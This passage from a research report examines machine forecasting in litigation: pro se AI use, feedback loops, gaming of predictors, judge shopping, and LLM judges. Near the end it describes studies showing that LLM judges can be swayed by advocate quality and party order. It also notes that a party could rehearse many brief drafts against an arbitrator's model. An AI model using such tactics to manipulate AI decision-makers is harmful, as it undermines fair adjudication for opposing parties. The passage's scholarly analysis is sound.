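Debt collection may be the most common example. The number of these lawsuits in the US rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, when they made up about a quarter of civil cases, according to Pew Charitable Trusts figures cited by Engstrom and Engstrom. Many of the people sued never respond, so the collector wins by default. A model trained on such cases would correctly forecast that the collector will probably win the next one too. A debtor who saw that forecast might decide that responding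 was pointless, even though the forecast was gloomy largely because other debtors hadn't responded. Debtors can't rely on contingency-fee lawyers for help, since a debtor who wins usually gets no award to share.

### What the briefs predict

In *Does Lawyering Matter?* (2022), Tippett, Alexander and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a lawyer's work are associated with winning. They collected the briefs from 444 federal employment cases in which one side, nearly always the employer, had asked for summary judgment and the judge had granted or denied the whole request. Judges granted 76% of the employers' requests. Because the parties write their briefs before the judge rules, the briefs couldn't reveal the outcome as the text of a finished judgment can.

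The cases a brief cited predicted the ruling better than its style did. All 11 briefs that shared no citations with any other brief lost. Average sentence length made no difference. Words like "clearly" and "obviously", which teachers of legal writing warn against, were associated with slightly more wins.

The best model based on citations scored 0.477 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure used in the Brazilian study of appeals. But knowing only whether a brief came from the side asking for summary judgment gives a score of 0.481, because that side usually wins. Tippett and colleagues take the near-tie as evidence that research matters, since they didn't tell the model which side had written the brief. However, one of the model's inputs could reveal the side. It measured how often briefs from the same side that cited the same cases had won, and that number is usually high for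 employers and low for workers. A better test is whether citations can separate winners from losers on the same side. On that test, the scores were 0.18 for briefs requesting summary judgment and 0.19 for briefs opposing it, so citations helped only a little.

Even that doesn't show that citing a particular case helps a party win. One of the most predictive citations was Hawkins v. PepsiCo, which held that a personality conflict can be a legitimate reason for firing someone. An employer whose facts resemble those in Hawkins has a good defense before its lawyer writes anything. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the lawyer's skill from the strength of the case.

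People without lawyers scored lower on every measure of style and citation, and the largest gaps were in citations. Tippett and colleagues propose a free tool to narrow these gaps. A worker's lawyer, for instance, would upload the employer's brief, and the tool would find the cases that other workers had cited in reply and rank them by how often those workers won. The tool would need a large, free collection of briefs and rulings, and the US has none. The federal courts charge ten cents a page for documents, and they refused to waive the fees for this study.

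### More people in court

Chatbots have since made it easy for anyone to cite legal authorities, but chatbot users have not clearly benefited. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analyzed about 2.8 million federal civil cases. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterward. The average number of their cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing in complaints that people without lawyers filed in civil rights and certain other statutory cases. Complaints with strong signs of it cited many more authorities than the others, but 61% of them ended in dismissal, compared with 54% of the others, and these plaintiffs were no more likely to win.

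This doesn't show that AI hurt anyone's case, because writing style is only an indirect sign of AI use and people with weaker claims may be more likely to rely on a chatbot. Some of them might never have sued without one, so even a small chance of success would be a gain. But the result is a reason not to assume that a brief with more citations is a better one.

So far, people seem to be responding more to AI help with drafting than to AI forecasts. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that federal cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, rose by 62% between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years. There was no rise in California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers may not appear. A chatbot can't save much work on a one-page form, but a forecast would be as useful in small claims as in any other court.

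Forecasting from a layperson's own account is also difficult. In *Judges Are from Mars, Pro Se Litigants Are from Venus*, Branting, Balhana and colleagues (2020) tried to predict which of 5,842 complaints about lawyers' misconduct a state bar association would close without a full investigation. Models using the complainants' own words did barely better than chance, with a Matthews score of 0.02. Staff at the association then read each complaint and recorded which rules the lawyer might have broken. A model using only those records scored 0.38. Branting and colleagues concluded that people without lawyers seldom know which facts they need to establish or how to organize them.

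Today's language models interpret text far better than those programs, which mostly counted words and phrases, and they can prompt users for missing information. But someone still has to notice when the answer is wrong. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers give AI the kind of descriptions most likely to cause errors, and are the least able to recognize those errors. It also criticizes the standard tests of legal AI for assuming that the user is a lawyer. A model's score on such a test may therefore be a poor measure of how useful its forecast would be to the waitress with the $4,000 claim.

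People who use AI for legal problems may also do worse when the other side has a lawyer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI this way. The posters described a favorable outcome in 50% of disputes in which neither side had a lawyer, but in only 26% of those in which the opponent had one. Nobody verified these accounts, and opponents may hire lawyers mainly for the harder disputes, so the gap doesn't show how much the opponent's lawyer affected the outcome.

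### A public tool that doesn't predict

JusticeBot, a free website for tenants and landlords in Quebec, deliberately makes no forecast. Users choose a problem, such as a tenant who keeps paying late, and answer the questions a judge would consider. Quebec law lets a landlord end the lease if the tenant is "frequently" late and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result, but it doesn't define "frequently". The site therefore shows how judges have applied the word. For example, one judge decided that seven late payments in 12 months were frequent, while two in three months were not. Users decide which cases theirs resembles. They get an explanation of the law, the outcomes of similar cases, and possible next steps, such as negotiating or filing a claim.

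Westermann and Benyekhlef chose this design partly because earlier research had found it hard to predict new housing cases. The design avoids giving people a false percentage, but it leaves a difficult judgment to someone with no legal training. Users may also make their own forecasts from the examples. For each vague term, the site shows up to five cases where the judge found that the term applied and up to five where the judge found that it didn't. Someone who sees five of each could easily conclude that the odds are even, whatever the real proportion is.

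People used the site more than 20,000 times between its launch in July 2021 and May 2023. Nearly 90% came from the website of Quebec's housing tribunal, which suggests a public tool needs a court's help to reach users. Over a recent 60-day period, 52% of users chose "Other" as their problem, either because the site didn't cover it or because they couldn't find it. Only 35 people answered the survey at the end. Of these, 89% would recommend the site, and 63% said it had given them the information they needed to understand their situation. People who reach the end and answer a survey are probably more satisfied than other users, and the results don't show whether anyone won a case or kept a home because of the site.

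A public forecasting tool would need better data than most courts have. Engstrom and Engstrom think such tools are unlikely to rival private ones, because courts don't know what most cases settle for and judges won't want to appear to have prejudged a case. The Mexico City calculator avoided both problems, because the court's records showed what workers had received and researchers, not judges, gave out the forecasts.

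## What happens to the law when forecasts decide which cases are fought?

In the United States, Britain and other common-law countries, courts make part of the law. A higher court's ruling is a precedent, which lower courts have to follow in similar cases. But a court can rule only on disputes that someone brings to it and doesn't settle. If lawyers use forecasts to decide which clients to take and which cases to settle, the forecasts also influence which legal questions the courts answer.

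### From old rulings to new ones

The law professor Charlotte Alexander has described how forecasting could create a feedback loop. A developer trains a tool on past rulings, and the tool gives a new case a low chance if similar cases have lost or if none has ever reached court. When lawyers turn away clients with such cases, the claims that reach court are mostly of kinds that have won before, and the new rulings resemble the old ones. Developers train the next version of the tool on those rulings, which makes it even less likely to rate an unusual claim highly. Alexander calls the law in such a loop endogenous, a term she takes from the scholar Lauren Edelman, because the law's output has become its input.

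Alexander's main example is Elisa B. v. Superior Court, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins whom Emily had conceived by artificial insemination while the two women were together. The statute referred to a "mother" and a "father", and no California court had decided such a case. The court drew a rule from earlier disputes, including one about a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and required Elisa to pay. Alexander doubts that a tool would have predicted this, so a lawyer who relied on one might have turned Emily away. This doubt is convincing for a model that looks up similar cases, because it would have found hardly any. Today's language models can work out such analogies, but predicting how many of them a court will accept would still involve guesswork.

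The argument doesn't depend on the tool being inaccurate. Alexander assumes that it has all the data it needs and works as intended.

### A claim that never gets its appeal

Suppose tenants begin to sue landlords over apartments that become dangerously hot in summer. No appeals court has decided whether landlords have a duty to keep apartments cool. Trial judges have decided 50 of these cases and tenants have won 10, so a forecasting tool estimates the next tenant's chances at 20%. If a single appeals court ruling established the duty, tenants would win 45% of the time.

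A hypothetical forecasting tool gives a type of claim a 20% chance of winning because claimants won 10 of the 50 cases on record. Each claim is worth $100,000 and takes $10,000 worth of a lawyer's time. A lawyer who receives one-third of any award needs a 30% chance of winning to break even, so every lawyer who trusts the tool declines. If all lawyers decline, there are no new cases to appeal, and the appeals court never answers the legal question these claims raise. When the developer retrains the tool a year later, the record hasn't changed, so the forecast is still 20%.

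This forecast is correct, since a tenant who sued tomorrow would have a 20% chance of winning, and nothing in the data will ever contradict it. The 45% appears nowhere in the records because it would apply after a ruling that no court has made.

One might expect some firm to pay for the appeal as an investment. After a favorable ruling, a lawyer would earn an average of $15,000 from each case, or $5,000 more than it costs. Suppose that taking one case through an appeal costs the firm $40,000 and has a one-in-four chance of producing the ruling. To break even, the firm would have to expect

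$40,000 / (0.25 × $5,000) = 32

later cases of its own. But any lawyer can use a precedent for free. If 400 tenants have such claims, an attempt to get the ruling is worth $500,000 to their lawyers as a group, and yet a firm that expects only five of those tenants as clients would lose money on it.

Several things could break the loop. A very large firm might expect 32 cases, and an advocacy group or a government agency might want the ruling for its own sake. If AI cut the cost of the lawyer's work from $10,000 to $6,000, the break-even chance of winning would drop to 18% and the claim would become worth taking. A legislature could create the duty. A tenant could also sue without a lawyer, as more people now do. Clarence Gideon wrote his own petition to the Supreme Court from prison, and his case overturned the precedent behind Kort's predictions.

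The tool could help by showing that no appeals court has ruled on the question, so a lawyer would know that the 20% may not last. Alexander suggests giving extra weight in training to unusual claims that succeeded. That might raise the forecast above 30%, but the tenant's real chance would still be 20%, so the first lawyers to trust the forecast would be funding a test of the claim without knowing it.

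### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formulate this kind of problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In their notation, θ (theta) stands for the numbers that training sets inside the model, and so for the model itself. Z is a single case, made up of its features and its outcome. D(θ) is the distribution of cases, meaning the mix of cases and outcomes that arises when people use model θ. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), is the penalty for the model's error on case Z, such as the squared gap between forecast and outcome, and E stands for the average over all cases. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases that it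 helps to bring about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The performatively optimal model, θₒ, is the one with the lowest performative risk. To find it, one would have to compare every model on the cases that would arise if people used that model. The definition of a performatively stable model, θₛ, is less demanding:

θₛ is the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₛ)

When the cases are held fixed at those that arise under θₛ, no other model does better on them. A developer who retrained the model on those cases would get the same model back.

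Retraining repeatedly chooses the best model for the cases that arose under the previous one. A model is stable if retraining no longer changes it. Because retraining never considers which cases a different model would have produced, it can stop at a stable model even though another would do better on the cases it would produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the optimal model usually takes exploration, because it requires knowing how the world would respond to models nobody has used. In the tenants' case, exploring would mean filing some of the lawsuits the tool advises against.

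An example adapted from a coin-flip problem in the 2020 paper shows how the two can differ. In it, half of all claims have strong evidence and would win 70% of the time if nobody saw a forecast. The other half have weak evidence and would win 30% of the time. Lawyers work harder on cases with good forecasts, so the win rate rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the forecast is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

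The first model forecasts that strong claims will win 70% of the time. Once lawyers use it, those claims win 74% of the time. The retrained model forecasts 74%, and the claims win 74.8% of the time. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the win rate both settle at 75%. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.1875. But a model that forecast 83.3% for strong claims and 16.7% for weak ones would have a lower error, 0.1833, even though the strong claims would win only 76.7% of the time. The exaggerated forecasts would make outcomes more certain, which would lower the error by more than the exaggeration raised it. A developer who tried this model and then kept retraining it would end up back at 75%.

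The optimal model is the one that minimizes whatever loss the developer chose, which may have little to do with good law. In the hot-apartment example, a developer who cares only about accuracy has no reason to change the 20% forecast, because claims that nobody brings produce no errors. To give the developer a reason, the loss would have to include something else, such as good claims that go unheard.

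Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining reaches a single stable model, close to the optimal one, if the loss is mathematically well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the cases. Lawyers with a 30% cutoff break the second condition, because raising a forecast from 29% to 31% moves them from taking none of the cases to taking all of them. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that without such conditions, a stable model can be far from optimal.

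*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a developer can always find forecasts that are calibrated to the outcomes they influence, even when people act on whether a forecast passes a cutoff. But such forecasts can be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability always ends up one percentage point from the forecast, on the side nearer to 50%. A forecaster who says about 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but has a squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this example. One who says 0% or 100% has an error of only 0.01. An outsider who checked the first forecaster's record would find nothing wrong.

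The original framework assumes that the same model always leads to the same cases. Because precedents last, the "stateful" version that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe fits case law better. In that version, the next cases depend on both the forecasts and the current state of the world. The tenants' claim then has two stable situations. In one, the forecast is 20% and nobody sues. In the other, the appeals court has ruled, the forecast is 45% and tenants sue regularly. The forecasts are correct in both, and which one the tenants get depends on whether someone once sued despite the 20% forecast.

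Forecasts can also become wrong because people act on them. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, Engstrom and Gelbach (2020) imagine that judges grant 60% of motions to dismiss injury claims in one district and 20% in another. Defendants who learn this will try to move their cases to the first district. But if the rates differ only because plaintiffs in the second district have stronger claims, moving the cases won't make them easier to dismiss. If the districts had equal numbers of cases and all the second district's cases moved, the first district's rate would fall to 40%, and the forecast of 60% would be wrong. Engstrom and Gelbach think that forecasts and behavior might eventually reach a balance in which the forecasts are right, possibly because people act on them.

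### How much predictability is good for the law?

Stiglitz starts with the benefits of prediction. People can obey the law only if they know what it requires, and a company can use a good forecast to learn in advance whether its plan is legal. Fewer people then break the law by mistake, and courts can spend their time on harder cases. But a forecast trained on past cases describes the law as it has been. A landlord who learns that tenants win 20% of cases about overheated apartments, and that no lawyer will take such a case, has little reason to install air conditioning.

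Stiglitz mainly worries that the law will develop more slowly. In the early 1950s, Thurgood Marshall, the lawyer leading the campaign against racially segregated schools, doubted that a majority of the Supreme Court was ready to overrule the precedent allowing "separate but equal" facilities. A predictive model would probably have forecast a loss, but the campaigners went ahead and won Brown v. Board of Education in 1954. Stiglitz therefore doesn't expect forecasts to stop such cases altogether. Most legal change, though, comes from ordinary cases in which a court decides that an old rule doesn't fit new facts. Those cases are more easily lost to settlement, because nobody outside the dispute notices.

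Another drawback is that courts write fewer opinions. A settlement ends a dispute without explaining to anyone else what the law requires. Stiglitz takes this concern from a debate about settlement that long predates these tools. In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) rejected the view that settling is generally better than a judgment. For Fiss, a court's job is to interpret the values in the Constitution and the statutes and to bring reality closer to them, which it can't do when the parties settle. In *The History of an Idea* (2009), Fiss traced the essay to the civil rights era and to the belief that a court's purpose is "justice, not peace".

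In economic theories of the common law, too, the law improves only if people keep bringing cases, though the theories disagree about what improves it. In the 1970s, Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that inefficient rules cause more lawsuits than efficient ones, so courts get more chances to replace the inefficient ones. Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer later modeled judges who change the law by distinguishing new facts from old ones.

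The law can stop developing even without machine forecasts. *Litigation and the Evolution of Legal Remedies* (Fon and Parisi, 2002) models plaintiffs who sue only when they expect to gain, which depends partly on the current state of the law. *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) models a court that doesn't know the ideal rule but can learn it from cases, while its past decisions affect which cases arise. As the law develops, people have less reason to do anything legally controversial, so the law settles with some questions still open because nobody brings the cases that would answer them. Forecasts could make this happen sooner by helping people identify risky choices more precisely.

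Judges might come to rely on forecasts too. Chief Justice Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage". Baade raised a similar worry about statistical patterns in 1963.

Stiglitz also describes how the problem might correct itself. If courts write fewer opinions, forecasting tools have less data to train on and their forecasts get worse. Parties then misjudge their chances more often, more cases go to judgment, and the law starts to develop again. This could keep the law from stalling completely, but the resulting balance would not necessarily be a good one.

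### The case against worrying

Lawyers rejected weak cases long before they had forecasting software. In 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues documented that employment lawyers were moving from discrimination claims, which they thought were hard to win, to unpaid-wage claims, which were easier to prove. Even people with good discrimination claims had trouble finding a lawyer. On this view, a forecasting tool only quantifies a judgment that lawyers already made by instinct.

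Lawyers don't all have the same instincts. Suppose one lawyer in fifty is optimistic enough to take a hot-apartment case. If 100 tenants each ask a different lawyer, the chance that at least one of them gets a lawyer is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If all 100 lawyers follow the same tool and it advises against these cases, the chance is zero. The overconfidence that Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found among lawyers harms clients who lose, but it also brings some cases to court that a better-informed lawyer would have refused. Competing tools that disagree would preserve some of this variety.

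Some litigants pursue cases they will probably lose. Campaigning lawyers on the left and the right choose cases to change the law, government lawyers sometimes do the same, and companies may also want a ruling. In the model in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants* (Parameswaran and Samuel, 2025), plaintiffs sometimes settle or drop claims even when litigation costs them nothing, while defendants who care about the long run may create test cases to get the law clarified. Litigants who want to change the law would probably bring a case like Brown v. Board of Education whatever the forecast. They are less likely to pay to litigate a small question about apartment cooling, and most legal change comes from small questions.

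The strongest reply is that producing precedents through trials is expensive. If a trial costs the two sides $30,000 together and one case in 200 would produce a useful precedent, then refusing to let any of them settle would cost $6 million per precedent. Most disputes over unpaid invoices raise no new legal question, and it would be cruel to make the parties keep fighting for the benefit of legal scholarship. Issacharoff and Klonoff remark in *The Public Value of Settlement* that Fiss relies, perhaps disproportionately, on courts to articulate society's values. Legislatures can also change the law, and they can do so without waiting for someone to sue.

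This reply works best if forecasts mainly settle routine cases. They might, since Lera and colleagues' model was confident mostly about cases that seemed clear anyway. But uncertain forecasts can lead to settlements too. And a new kind of claim may get a forecast that appears confident of a low chance of success, rather than uncertain, because the few courts that have heard such claims had no precedent to rely on.

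Forecasts might bring new kinds of cases to court. In the early 2000s, Gregg Shavitz, a personal injury lawyer in South Florida, discovered by accident that some clients had claims for unpaid wages. He went on to build one of the busiest overtime practices in the country. A tool that searched court records for claims that win more often than lawyers expect could make such discoveries routine. Lawyers could also use forecasts to fill most of their practice with safe cases and spend some of the profit on risky ones. But a search of past outcomes would not have helped Emily B., because it can only find claims that have already succeeded somewhere.

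### What has anyone observed?

Researchers have observed parts of the loop, but not the whole of it. Developers train the tools on past rulings, and the Mexico City experiment is good evidence that forecasts can change which cases settle, at least in the short run.

The evidence that forecasts change which cases people file is weaker. In the related Mexican study, predictions did not change how many workers sued, and no one seems to have measured whether American lawyers turn away different clients once they have a forecasting tool. Most of the in-house teams in Norton Rose Fulbright's survey didn't use predictive analytics, so any effect on American law so far is probably small.

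Research unrelated to AI shows that the choice of cases affects the law. *The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) examined 461 state appeals decisions in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005 that concerned the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm. The law never settled and developed differently in different states, and the claims plaintiffs chose to bring influenced its direction. This supports Alexander's assumption that new cases change the law, but it is also a reason to doubt that the law easily stops changing. Stiglitz cites research by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who found that state courts were deciding fewer disputes about online consumer contracts and so had fewer chances to develop the rules. This shows how an area of law can run short of cases, but it isn't evidence that forecasts have caused a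 shortage anywhere.

The last step, in which forecasts change rulings and those rulings alter the next forecasts, is still theoretical. Researchers usually study performative prediction with simulated data, or with real data and a simulated reaction. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has recorded how a real population's data change as an institution deploys one model after another. Recording this for case law would be especially slow, because an appeal can take years and a new question may reach an appeals court only once. Court files also leave out the most important cases, the ones that lawyers declined. A vendor could begin to fill that gap by recording the claims that lawyers looked up and later checking which were filed.

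## How can litigants game a predictor?

In the hot-apartment example, lawyers changed the court record unintentionally by turning down claims that looked unprofitable. Litigants can also deliberately change the information a model uses. They gain from this only when someone else acts on the score, such as an insurer deciding what to offer, a funder choosing which lawsuits to finance, or a judge who consults the model.

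### When gaming pays

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people. The other, Contestant, sees the classifier and can change the features it reads, at a cost. If x is Contestant's real set of features, f(y) is the classifier's verdict on an altered set y, and c(x, y) is the cost of the alteration, Contestant picks the y that maximizes

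f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will bear any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance, and no cost for a change that leaves the verdict unchanged. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

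Suppose an employer's insurer runs every new complaint through a model. The insurer offers $20,000 if the model gives the worker at least a 50% chance of winning, and $8,000 otherwise. One worker's complaint scores 44%. Her lawyer charges $500 to rewrite it to resemble complaints that won, and the score rises to 52%. The offer goes up by $12,000, although the facts of the case haven't changed. If the complaint had scored 20%, rewording might never have raised it to 50%, and the lawyer would not have rewritten it.

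The insurer can counter this by raising its cutoff from 50% to 58%. If worthwhile rewording adds at most eight points, only complaints that deserve at least 50% can reach the new cutoff. Hardt and colleagues prove that this general kind of defense is nearly optimal for some types of cost, but that for others even a roughly optimal classifier is too hard to compute. The higher cutoff also forces honest people to reword. A worker without a lawyer whose plain complaint scores 55% would have received the higher offer under the old cutoff but now gets the lower one.

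Keeping the model secret does not reliably prevent gaming, because details leak and outsiders can infer the rules from the decisions. A law firm with hundreds of claims against the same insurer will eventually notice which complaints get good offers.

### A better case or only a better score

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which changes the true outcome as well. They measure the improvement that a model f encourages as

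I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the true outcome and E is the average over everyone. For the worker, Y could be 1 if she would win in court and 0 if she would lose. If her lawyer finds a colleague who witnessed the dismissal, her score and her real chances both rise. If the lawyer only swaps phrases, the score rises alone.

Citations are harder to classify. In the study by Tippett and colleagues, briefs that cited certain cases won more often, but perhaps only because strong facts call for those citations. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem for a company that hires programmers partly by their contributions to free software. The hiring rule produces better programmers only if contributing builds skill, but skilled people may simply contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a model to encourage improvement requires solving a problem of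 cause and effect, which past cases alone often can't settle.

A predictor can encourage people to build stronger cases even when it rewards something that has no effect on the outcome. If a predictor for wage claims favors exact dates and hours, the easiest way to supply them may be to keep a diary at work, and the diary is good evidence. But most of the facts of a lawsuit are fixed before anyone drafts a complaint. In the mathematical model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), when real improvement is difficult enough, everyone who responds to the predictor chooses manipulation.

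Irrelevant details can change a legal predictor's output. *Knowledge is Power* (2022) reports that changing legally irrelevant information in the facts of Strasbourg cases altered at least 14.4% of LEGAL-BERT's predictions. A redesigned version kept the same prediction in more than 99% of cases, so developers can reduce the weakness. In this study, researchers altered the facts. Nobody seems to have documented a litigant rewording a complaint to fool an opponent's model, and such rewording would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drafting.

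### Choosing the court and the judge

The best-documented way for litigants to improve their odds without strengthening their case is to choose the court or judge that decides it. Plaintiffs in the United States can often sue in several places, and defendants can ask to move the case. Picking a court for advantage is called forum shopping, and picking a particular judge is judge shopping. Engstrom and Gelbach write that American courts mostly tolerate forum shopping, and they quote a customer of the analytics company Ravel Law who praised its software for showing how types of cases fare in a jurisdiction.

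Most of the 94 federal district courts assign cases to judges at random, but some do so only within a division of the district. U.S. Courts explains that a few divisions have a single judge, so a plaintiff who files there knows who will get the case. The Justice Department complained in a court filing, quoted by Law & Crime, that Texas had sued the federal government 28 times in federal courts in Texas, always in one of seven divisions. According to the Brennan Center, many patent owners sued in Waco, Texas, where the division's only judge had begun trying to attract patent cases. The district responded by assigning patent cases at random among its 12 judges.

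Random assignment removes most of the value of knowing one judge's record. Suppose one judge in a district rules for patent owners 80% of the time and the other 11 do so 40% of the time. A patent owner who could choose that judge would have an 80% chance of winning, but random assignment lowers it to about 43%. The owner can still look for a district with a better average.

Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman found that in challenges to immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump, liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for forums but only conservative ones shopped for judges, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026). The limited evidence so far suggests that the federal judiciary's 2024 policy in favor of district-wide assignment has not stopped either practice. In October 2026 the federal government was accused of judge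 shopping after the Federal Trade Commission sued a transgender health organization in a conservative-friendly Texas district, as Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* reports.

None of these accounts describes the use of predictive software, which the plaintiffs hardly needed. The court's rules show which judge will get the case, and news outlets report on the judge's reputation, as in KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O'Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). Analytics could matter more where the choice is less obvious, such as between two districts with a dozen unfamiliar judges each. Even then, the advantage might not last, because a court known to be fast will attract more cases and slow down, as in Engstrom and Gelbach's two-district example.

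### Settling the cases that would look bad

A company with many similar cases can influence the data behind everyone else's forecasts. In a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the law professor Marc Galanter argued that repeat players can "play for rules". Unlike a one-time litigant, a repeat player cares about the precedent as well as the result of the present case, so it can settle cases that might produce a bad rule and fight those that might produce a good one. The published rulings will then tend to favor repeat players even if every judge is neutral.

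Suppose an employer has a 50% chance of losing a $100,000 claim and would spend $15,000 on the trial. Looking only at this case, it would pay up to $65,000 to settle. But if a loss would also set a precedent that costs it $10,000 in each of 100 later claims, it would pay up to $565,000. The worker would accept far less, so the case settles and the court never sets the precedent.

The same tactic can mislead a predictor even when no precedent is at stake. Suppose an insurer faces 100 claims, 40 of them strong (an 80% chance of winning) and 60 weak (a 20% chance). If courts decided them all, claimants would win about 44. If the insurer instead settles the strong claims and fights the weak ones, claimants win about 12 of the 60 judgments, and the success rate in the public record is 20%. If the court also records the settlements as dismissals, a model may count 12 wins in 100 claims. A model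 that can't tell strong claims from weak ones could give someone with a new, strong claim a forecast of 12%. The insurer's own forecasts don't have this problem, because its files include the confidential settlements.

An insurer can do this on purpose, whereas the feedback between forecasts and filings is unintended. But intent is hard to prove, because settling strong claims and fighting weak ones saves money anyway. Galanter called his essay "speculations" in its subtitle. Better forecasts would help insurers sort claims more accurately, and would also help large plaintiffs' firms, which can drop weak claims before a judge rules on them.

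### Showing only the good forecast

A party who buys several forecasts and reveals only the most favorable one can make a claim look considerably stronger than it is, even if every tool is unbiased. Suppose a plaintiff's real chance of winning is 50%, and she buys forecasts from five such tools, whose errors are independent and typically about ten percentage points. The highest forecast will be about 62% on average. With a chatbot, she can also change her description of the case and ask again until she likes the answer.

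The defendant may never see the other four forecasts. In American courts, the work-product doctrine generally protects material that a party's lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and Engstrom and Gelbach ask whether it should also cover machine output. An experienced insurer will suspect that there were other forecasts, but a person negotiating without a lawyer might not.

### Persuading a model that helps to decide

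A reworded complaint may get an inflated score from an insurer's model and still lose in court, because the judge never sees the score. If the judge also consults a model, rewording that improves only the score can change the outcome. Posner and Saran note in *Judge AI* (2026) that judges and arbitrators already use general language models.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (April 2026), Suttle and Lillis tested how much the quality of the arguments affects a language model's decision. They chose 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models played the advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of each case. Models in 20 set-ups then played the judge. In each of about 24,000 trials, the judge received the facts, the legal question and one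 argument per side, each written by a different advocate, and named a winner.

Because the advocates appeared on either side at random, each should have won about half of the time if only the merits mattered. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as the distance from an even split,

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. An advocate that wins 75 trials out of 100 gives a score of 0.25. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. With the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, the range was 66% to 79%.

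A low score doesn't always mean good judgment. The judge that scored 63% was GPT-5-nano with its reasoning set to the minimum, and it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. It seems to have been mostly unable to tell which argument was better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision least often, in 11% of trials, and that may be ordinary randomness. Without any arguments, one set-up of that model gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree in roughly 8% to 15% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time in one set-up but changed 18% of its decisions after the swap, which is too many for that kind of randomness to explain.

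Some of the persuasion comes from substance. In all eight match-ups of an advocate against itself, the version that had seen the real lawyers' arguments won more often, though usually by a small margin. But the judges may also respond to something that people don't value. They ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are an unreliable standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

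The study used only hard cases and did not test human judges, who presumably also rule more often for the better advocate. Lawyers cannot test drafts of a brief on a judge, but a lawyer who knows which commercial model an arbitrator uses can test 40 drafts on that model and file the one that wins most often. The advocates in the experiment had no such practice, so the results may understate what a determined party could achieve.

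Rehearsal would also show lawyers which kinds of argument to drop. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had tested on 31 US federal judges. The judges tended to favor a sympathetic defendant and gave little weight to precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. A lawyer who practiced on the model might therefore cut the client's remorse from the brief. That would be sensible if a similar model were going to assess the case, but a mistake if a human judge decided it alone.

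### Practicing on simulated justices

Lawyers have also begun using AI to rehearse for human judges. In *Facts & Fictions*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues describe a TED talk by Neal Katyal, who argued before the Supreme Court in the 2025 tariffs case, Learning Resources v. Trump. Katyal prepared with Harvey, one of the products that lawyers later tested on the Chatrie case. He had trained it on 25 years of the justices' questions and on their writings, and he said it predicted the outlines of the argument he would face. Josh Blackman objected that many of Harvey's questions shared only a topic with the real ones.

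*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested eight simulators on 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. Each simulator received the facts, the legal question and the argument so far, and had to produce a particular justice's next question. People who compared the questions often found the simulated ones realistic. The best simulator won 56% of its comparisons, while the justices' real questions won 41%, partly because justices sometimes talk about logistics in court.

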